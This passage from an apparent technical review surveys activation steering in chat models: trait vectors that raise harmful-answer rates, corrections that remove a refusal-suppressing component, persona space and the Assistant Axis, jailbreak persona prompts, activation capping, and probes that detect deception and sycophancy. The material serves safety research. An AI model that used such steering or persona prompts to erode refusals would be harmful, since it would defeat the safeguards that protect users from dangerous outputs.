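In a follow-up, Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, searched for the harmful component instead of assuming that it was the refusal direction. For each trait vector v, they learned a unit vector r̂, removed the component along it, and restored the original length:

v* = v − (v · r̂)r̂, rescaled to length ‖v‖

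They chose r̂ by gradient descent to make refusals of harmful requests as likely as possible, under two constraints. The model's predictions on questions about the trait had to stay close to those under the original vector, and the model couldn't refuse harmless requests more often than it did without steering. The weight on each constraint rose whenever the search violated it and fell otherwise.

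The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that drew unsafe answers, averaged over three traits and seven ways of presenting the requests.

| Model | No steering | Trait vector | Refusal direction removed | Learned direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 24.5 | 35.0 | 33.6 | 15.7 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 9.0 | 26.8 | 18.8 | 7.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5 | 12.5 | 10.8 | 2.3 |

The corrected vectors kept 88% of the original effect on the traits in Qwen2.5 14B and slightly strengthened it in the other two models. The improvement carried over to ways of presenting requests that the search hadn't used. It was less complete at high strength. For one trait in Llama, the rate at the strongest setting was still up to 12.5 points above the unsteered rate.

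Li and Kasneci conclude that the loss of safety comes from a separable part of the vector. Their results show that a model can express these traits without most of that loss. They are weaker evidence that the loss came from one direction in the original vector, because the correction can also add something new. For example, if v = (1, 0) and r̂ = (0.8, −0.6), removing the component along r̂ leaves (0.36, 0.48), and restoring the length gives (0.6, 0.8). The second coordinate has gone from 0 to 0.8. Removing one direction and rescaling can turn v into any vector of the same length less than 90° away. The search could therefore add a component that promotes refusal as well as remove one that suppresses it, which would explain why both Qwen models answered fewer harmful requests with the corrected vector than without steering.

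The same geometry undermines the test of how many dimensions the loss of safety occupies. For power-seeking in Qwen2.5 7B, removing one direction preserved the trait's full effect, while removing two made the model safer but halved the effect. Removing four or eight was no better than removing one. But removing a single direction already makes every vector within 90° available, and removing more adds no others. The differences must come from how well each search worked, so they don't measure the dimension of the safety loss.

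The directions learned for different traits were related, with cosines between 0.24 and 0.84. To test whether their common part was useful by itself, the researchers averaged the three directions for Qwen2.5 7B and removed the average from a sycophancy vector that had not been used in the search. The original sycophancy vector raised the rate of harmful answers by 10.6 percentage points, and the edited vector raised it by 4.7. When the researchers instead removed a direction learned for the sycophancy vector itself, the rate was 5.5 points below the unsteered level.

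A component common to the other traits therefore accounted for just over half of the rise in this case. The test is weak evidence on whether the correction preserves sycophancy, because the original vector had raised the sycophancy score by only 0.05 on a ten-point scale.

### Adding several vectors at once

Interference also matters to someone who wants to steer several behaviours together. If u and v have length 1 and cosine c, adding αu + βv moves the activation along u by

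α + βc

If two steering vectors have a cosine similarity of c = 0.1 and are applied at equal strength, each behaviour gets a push 10% stronger than intended, which is a small error. Perpendicular vectors avoid this error but can still interfere with each other. Two perpendicular pushes of length 10 add up to one of length 14.1, so the total disturbance is larger than from either alone. Together they can also cross a threshold in a later layer that neither would cross alone.

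In *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering*, Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) tested combinations of three vectors, for output language, refusal and conciseness, in four models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. They added each vector at a layer where it had worked well alone. They cite earlier work in which summing several behaviour vectors into one mostly failed, and a small experiment in which adding them at separate layers succeeded.

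Each combination's score is the harmonic mean of its success on every target and the relevance of the answers. The harmonic mean of 0.9 and 0.3 is 0.45, while their ordinary average is 0.6, so a combination can't make up for failure on one target by doing very well on another.

Steering language and refusal behaviour together scored higher on average than instructions in the prompt in all four models, while steering language and conciseness together generally scored lower. The cosines between the three kinds of vector were close to zero, except for a slightly positive one between language and conciseness in late layers. Kang and colleagues suggest that vectors may need to be nearly perpendicular to combine well.

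The evidence for this is weak. The positive cosines appeared in late layers, but the researchers added the vectors in earlier layers, and used different layers for language and conciseness. The comparison with prompting also depends on how well prompting works. A model can easily follow an instruction to be brief, but safety training works against an instruction to stop refusing, so steering had a much weaker baseline to beat on refusal. Adding all three vectors also beat prompting in every model, even though that combination includes the pair that did worst.

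Kang and colleagues also compared individual languages. In Qwen2.5 32B, adding the refusal-behaviour vector to language steering made results worse only for German and Russian, the two languages with the highest late-layer cosines. They call this support preliminary. Random vectors are also nearly perpendicular, so a small cosine is at best a weak sign that a combination will work.

### Vectors that avoid nuisance topics

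Some side effects come from the data used to compute the steering vector. If most examples of a behaviour are about cooking, its difference-in-means vector will partly be a cooking vector. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) remove such components using examples of other concepts.

They first average the activations for each concept and take the mean of these averages, μ. For a target concept t, the starting vector is δ = μ_t − μ. They then measure how activations for each concept c spread around the common centre:

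S_c = average of (h − μ)(h − μ)ᵀ over the examples of c

The next matrix compares the target with the other concepts:

A = S_t − r × (average of S_c over the other concepts)

The weight r sets the penalty on variation in the other concepts' activations. The eigenvectors of A with the largest eigenvalues are the directions in which the target's activations vary widely but the other concepts' activations don't. Projecting δ onto the first k of these eigenvectors gives the steering vector.

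Suppose the first coordinate carries the concept, the second carries a topic, and δ = (2, 1). Suppose also that S_t has 6 and 4 on its diagonal, the average for the other concepts has 1 and 6, and all other entries are zero. When r = 1, A has 5 and −2 on its diagonal. Keeping one eigenvector gives the steering vector (2, 0). This removes the topic component without topic labels. The method relies on the other concepts varying along the nuisance direction. If only the target's examples did so, the nuisance would be counted as part of the concept.

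To test the method, Xenos and colleagues skewed the training data towards one topic. They sorted the instructions for ten concepts into five topic groups and drew about 90% of the examples from one group. A comparison set of the same size kept the natural mix of topics. Before projection, the vector computed from the skewed data had a cosine of 0.849 with the topic's direction, which therefore accounted for 72% of the vector's squared length. Its steering score, which combines expression of the concept with fluency and relevance to the instruction, was 46% lower than with the natural mix. After projection, the cosine was 0.071 and the score was 12% lower than with the natural mix.

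Under the skew, the projected vector scored 0.543 on a scale from 0 to 2, compared with 0.306 for the unprojected one. Using the topic labels to remove the topic direction gave 0.583. Contamination therefore caused nearly all of the loss, and the projection recovered most of it.

The method also helped on data without a planted topic, where it outperformed six other steering methods on all four sets of tasks in three models. On the same benchmark of concepts, it scored 75–151% higher than the usual difference-in-means vector. Part of this gain came from measuring from the mean of many concepts, which helped independently of removing nuisance components. The scores don't include side effects on behaviours such as refusal, so it is still unclear whether cleaner vectors cause fewer of them.

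### Shared controls or contaminated vectors

A vector that steers a trait may also change refusal because expressing the trait requires moving along a direction that also controls refusal. In that case, every effective vector for the trait should affect refusal. The overlap may instead come from the prompts used to compute the vector, in which case another vector should produce the trait without the side effect.

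For safety, the evidence favours a combination of the two. The refusal direction predicted the side effects of many unrelated traits, and a component averaged over three traits also partly caused the harm from a fourth. We would expect this if refusal had a control that many vectors can move. But Li and Kasneci's corrected vectors show that steering the traits they tested doesn't require moving it much. Similarly, a vector for shorter answers raised the rate of harmful answers by 8 percentage points in Qwen2.5 7B, but the corrected version shortened answers just as much without the rise.

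The training prompts could explain why so many steering vectors affect compliance. Examples that show a trait may also sound more compliant than examples that don't, so a vector averaged from them would include compliance. These experiments didn't match the examples for compliance, so this explanation is a guess. Interaction in later layers could produce the same result even if the prompts were well matched.

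The evidence for a small set of shared controls is weaker outside refusal. Siu and colleagues found that social behaviours changed whichever behaviour they steered, but social behaviours may be easy to disturb rather than share a direction with the target. The two vectors that improved Llama's factual accuracy had opposite effects on how often it contradicted a text, which is easier to explain by what else each vector contained than by a shared control. Yap found that several trait vectors moved an agent from asking to acting. This may be a second example of a shared control, though random disturbance may account for part of the effect.

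## How many axes describe a model's range of traits

Steering one trait often changes others, which may mean that a model's traits depend on a few common axes. To look for these axes, researchers compute vectors for hundreds of roles or traits and run a principal component analysis on them. In several models, a few components account for most of the variance among the vectors. This describes how the vectors are arranged, but researchers need further experiments to find out whether the same axes control the model's behaviour.

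### Mapping 275 roles

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) mapped the characters that three open chat models can play. They used another language model to help write a list of 275 roles, from consultants and gamers to ghosts and hive minds, with five prompts for each. The chat models answered 240 questions under every prompt, giving 1,200 responses per role.

A judge model sorted the responses into three groups. In the first, the model fully took on the role. In the second, it showed some of the role's features but still identified as an AI. The researchers discarded the third group, in which the model didn't play the role. For each role, they averaged the middle-layer activations over the response tokens, separately for the first two groups, so one role could yield two vectors, such as "fully robot" and "somewhat robot". They then subtracted the average of all the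 role vectors and ran the component analysis. They call the result persona space.

They repeated the procedure with 240 traits, such as calm and flippant. This time each vector was a difference in means, like the persona vectors for single traits. The table gives the number of components needed to account for 70% of the variance among the vectors.

| Model | Role vectors | Components for roles | Components for traits |
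|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 448 | 4 | 4 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 463 | 8 | 4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 377 | 19 | 7 |

The first role component was similar in all three models. Bards, ghosts and other fantastical characters were at one end, and evaluators, reviewers and consultants were at the other. How the roles lined up with this component had a correlation above 0.92 between every pair of models. The default persona, the helpful assistant that developers train chat models to play, was 3% of the way in from one end of the range. On each of the next nine components, it was at least 27% of the way in from the nearer end.

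Later components were less consistent across models. In Qwen and Llama, the second component ran from collective characters such as swarms to individual ones such as teenagers. In Gemma, it ran from informal roles to systematic ones. Gemma's third component barely resembled the third in the other models. Some of these differences may be artefacts, since small changes in the data can mix or reorder components with similar variances.

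Lu and colleagues also gave the chat model's responses to the base version of Gemma, which has had no chat training. Its first three components had cosines of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83 with the chat model's. Both versions read the same text, so this shows that the base model already distinguishes the characters in much the same way, but not that it uses these axes when it writes its own text.

### Steering along the first axis

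For steering, Lu and colleagues mainly used a different vector, which they call the Assistant Axis. It is the average activation of the default assistant minus the average for the fully played roles. At the middle layer, its cosine with the first component was above 0.71, so the two vectors could be up to 45° apart, but they worked equally well in the interventions.

In one experiment, researchers told Qwen, Gemma and Llama to act as one of 50 roles near the assistant end of the axis, such as a debugger or a lawyer, and then asked questions like "Who are you?" Unsteered models typically accepted the role but still identified as an AI. Steering away from the assistant end made all three more likely to stop doing so. Qwen tended to invent a human life, Gemma more often took on nonhuman characters, and Llama did both about equally often. Under very strong steering, Llama and Gemma wrote in a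 mystical, theatrical style.

Another experiment used 1,100 prompts that told a model to adopt a persona likely to comply with harmful requests. Between 65.3% and 88.5% of the unsteered responses were harmful, depending on the model, and steering towards the assistant end lowered the rate substantially. The researchers also tried activation capping, which replaces h by

h − min(v̂ · h − τ, 0) v̂

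where v̂ is the Assistant Axis scaled to length 1 and τ is a threshold. If τ = 5, an activation with a component of 3 ends at 5, and one with a component of 7 doesn't change. Capping 8 layers in Qwen or 16 in Llama cut harmful responses by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on four tests of ability.

The axis also affected base models. Steering them towards the assistant end made their completions of phrases such as "My job is to" describe more therapists and consultants, and fewer people with a religious purpose.

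There is good evidence that this axis influences behaviour, but it leaves much of the behaviour unexplained. Lu and colleagues had models play a role for one turn, then sent a harmful request. A model's position on the axis in the first turn correlated with its rate of harmful answers at 0.39 to 0.52, so it accounts for 15–27% of the variance. The angel and demon roles are about equally far from the assistant on this axis, yet the demon role led to more harmful answers, so something else must explain the difference.

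### A match with human impressions of personality

Components are more convincing if they match a structure found independently. In *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs*, Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026) compared trait vectors from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with human judgements. They took 385 trait scales, such as warm–cold and vague–precise, from an online quiz in which volunteers rate fictional characters. For each end of a scale, they had the model act out ten situations as characters known for that trait. The trait vector is the difference between the average activations for the two ends.

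The first component accounted for 37% of the variance among these vectors and the second for 22%. Scales such as knowledgeable–ignorant and diligent–lazy aligned most with the first, and scales such as warm–cold and cruel–kind with the second. In 1968, Rosenberg and colleagues found a similar pair of dimensions, one intellectual and one social, in people's judgements of which trait words are alike.

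The match extends beyond two axes. Geng and colleagues calculated how closely each pair of traits was related, once from the human ratings and once from the model's vectors. Over all 73,920 pairs, the two sets of results correlated at 0.76. After they removed the first component from every vector, the correlation was still 0.61, so most of the match doesn't depend on the largest axis.

Part of the correlation may come from the prompts, which named characters from the same quiz that supplied the human ratings. For 220 traits, the researchers could also compute vectors from prompts without names, which lowered the correlation from 0.78 to 0.64, still far above chance.

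The two leading components explain only part of the variance. The third explains less than 10%, so reaching 70% takes at least four components. Reaching 90% takes 21, and the participation ratio is 5.2. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that a matching geometry doesn't establish that the model uses it, and they ran no steering experiments.

### Twenty values on a circle

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz arranged human values in a circle. Compatible values, such as benevolence and concern for all people, are close together, while conflicting ones, such as independence and conformity, are on opposite sides. Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Geometry*, asked whether steering vectors for 20 values have the same arrangement.

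If the values are evenly spaced, neighbours are 18° apart, and two values that are k steps apart should have a cosine of

cos(18° × k)

The theory predicts a cosine of 0.95 between neighbouring vectors, 0 between vectors five steps apart and −1 between opposites. Vectors that fitted it perfectly would all lie in one plane, so two components would describe them. The researchers subtracted the average of the 20 vectors and compared the cosines of all 190 pairs with the prediction.

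They tested seven steering methods on the base versions of Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B. The first four methods in the table start from differences between activations, and the last three optimise the vector for its effect on the output. "Match" is the rank correlation with the theory. "Gain" is the percentage-point increase in how often the model chose the answer expressing the target value.

| Method | Match, Qwen | Gain, Qwen | Match, Llama | Gain, Llama |
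|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder features | 0.51 | 10.0 | 0.42 | 19.9 |
| Difference in means | 0.46 | 11.7 | 0.50 | 17.6 |
| Rotation | 0.40 | 9.4 | 0.49 | 17.6 |
| Steering in many small steps | 0.27 | 9.7 | 0.31 | 6.6 |
| Preference training | 0.12 | 8.9 | 0.11 | 6.3 |
| Gradient descent on answers | 0.11 | 9.6 | −0.05 | 6.0 |
| Approximate training step | 0.03 | 5.5 | −0.04 | 7.5 |

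Even the best match accounts for only about a quarter of the variance in the cosines. The published p-value, below 10⁻¹³, overstates the certainty because it treats the pairs as independent, even though each value appears in 19 of them. Geng and colleagues avoided this problem by shuffling the traits and recomputing the correlation 10,000 times. In the chat version of Qwen, the correlation for the best match fell to 0.33.

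Abootorabi and colleagues conclude that the optimised vectors may rely on shortcuts, because they steer about as well as the others without matching the theory. This fits the results for Qwen. In Llama, however, the three methods that matched the theory most closely had more than twice the gain of any other, so a poor match there may partly reflect a weak vector.

The match also coincided with more predictable side effects. Steering towards one value with vectors from activation differences tended to strengthen compatible values and weaken opposing ones. The optimised vectors had less regular effects on other values.

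The geometry of steering vectors depends on the method used to compute them. Two sets of vectors for the same 20 values in the same model can have quite different cosines, so describing each set could take a different number of components.

### Why few components don't mean few directions

Four components can describe most of the variation among hundreds of role vectors even if many more directions shape the model's behaviour. One reason is that each role vector is an average over many responses, and averaging removes much of the variation among individual responses. Suppose roles differ along one dimension, with variance 4, and individual responses also vary along 1,000 other dimensions, with variance 1 in each. The role dimension then accounts for 4/1,004, or 0.4%, of the variance among individual responses. If each role vector averages 1,000 independent responses, the variance in each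 of the other dimensions falls to 0.001, and the role dimension accounts for 4/5, or 80%, of the variance among role vectors. The other dimensions may still affect what the model writes.

Lu and colleagues found that the components of persona space accounted for only 19.4–33.6% of the variance in activations, depending on the model, across 18,777 responses to real chat prompts. A random subspace with one dimension for every role vector would account for less than 10% on average. Lu and colleagues think the remaining variance probably concerns content and syntax. It could therefore include behaviours that people steer, such as the output language.

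The list of roles also affects the count. Suppose 100 roles differ only along one axis and another 100 differ by equal amounts along a second axis. Each axis has half the variance, so it takes two components to reach 70% of the variance. If we add 300 more roles of the first kind, the first axis has 80% and one component is enough, although the model hasn't changed. In Llama, switching from roles to traits reduced the count from 19 to 7, though Lu and colleagues also computed the two kinds of vector differently.

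Rare traits are easy to miss for the same reason. If 3 of 275 roles have a trait, it contributes about 1/23 as much variance as an equally strong trait that half the roles have. An axis for a dangerous behaviour that few characters show could therefore rank very low among the components.

The 70% threshold is a convention, and other thresholds can give very different numbers. Suppose 24 components have these shares of the variance:

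- one each with 50%, 20% and 10%
- two with 5% each
- nine with 1% each
- ten with 0.1% each

Two components reach 70%, five reach 90%, and 14 reach 99%. The participation ratio is about 3.3. All four numbers describe the same space.

Finally, a component with little variance can have a large effect. For small changes, a component in the list above with 1% of the variance has as much average effect on the next prediction as the one with 50% if the output is 50 times as sensitive to the smaller component. In a steering experiment, the researcher chooses the length of the push, so a component's natural variance doesn't limit its effect. The trained vectors of Cai and colleagues illustrate this.

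### Detecting behaviour in persona coordinates

A few components may help researchers detect unwanted behaviour even if they don't control everything. A linear probe trained on one dataset often fails on another because it has learned accidental features of the first. Mahadik and Skapars (2026) tried to prevent this in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* by giving probes only an activation's components along the first three persona axes.

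They built these axes specifically to detect deception and sycophancy. For deception, they used eight deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor, and seven honest ones, such as a fact checker; for sycophancy, they used five characters of each kind. They then trained probes on each of ten datasets and tested them on the others. In Llama 3.2 3B, the persona coordinates improved detection for most pairs of different training and test datasets, but sometimes worsened it when the training and test examples came from the same dataset. An 8-billion-parameter model gave broadly similar results.

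This suggests that persona axes capture something about deception and sycophancy that carries over between datasets. But some of the improvement could come from using fewer coordinates. The training sets had 84 to 599 examples, while an activation in the smaller model has 3,072 coordinates, so probes on full activations could easily overfit. The researchers compared their axes with random ones and with the main components of each dataset, but in the separate tests for deception and sycophancy the random control had only one dimension. Three random dimensions would be a fairer comparison. The results also concern detection rather than steering.

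In *Where is the Mind?*, the philosophers Beckmann and Butlin (2026) use the low dimension of persona space to argue that personas could be what separates one mind from another in a language model. They note that the evidence comes from a single study.

### Testing whether the axes are causal

Lu and colleagues interpreted the components after the first mainly by looking at which roles and traits aligned with them, and say that a more rigorous understanding would require steering. Researchers could compute the components from half of the roles, steer in both directions along each component, and measure behaviours that were not used to find the components, such as refusal, tool use and admitting mistakes. They should test the twentieth and fiftieth components as well as the first few, and size the pushes so that they affect unrelated text equally, as Sadeghi and Becker did.

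Adding any vector that overlaps with an axis causes some movement along it, so movement is not enough evidence by itself. *Many Are My Names* (2026), which studies the assistant and its personas with a sparse autoencoder, corrects for this. At each later layer, it uses random autoencoder directions to estimate how much movement a given overlap produces on its own, then measures how much more a chosen direction produces. This still measures only activations, so researchers would also need to score the text.

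A more direct test of whether four axes are enough would use steering vectors for traits that were not in the original list. Researchers would split each vector into the part inside the first four components and the remainder, then steer with each part separately. If four axes are enough, the first part should have nearly the full effect on the trait and the remainder almost none. If steering with the remainder at moderate strength also changes the trait, the trait depends on directions that the four components miss.

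The number of distinct effects could also be smaller than the number of components. Yap's five trait vectors were nearly perpendicular but mostly pushed an agent from asking towards acting. Researchers could check for this with a table showing how much steering along each component (the rows) changes each behaviour (the columns). If all the rows were roughly multiples of one another, the components would be different ways of producing a single pattern of change. If the late components had rows unlike any of the early ones, a count based on 70% of the variance would have left out axes that shape behaviour.
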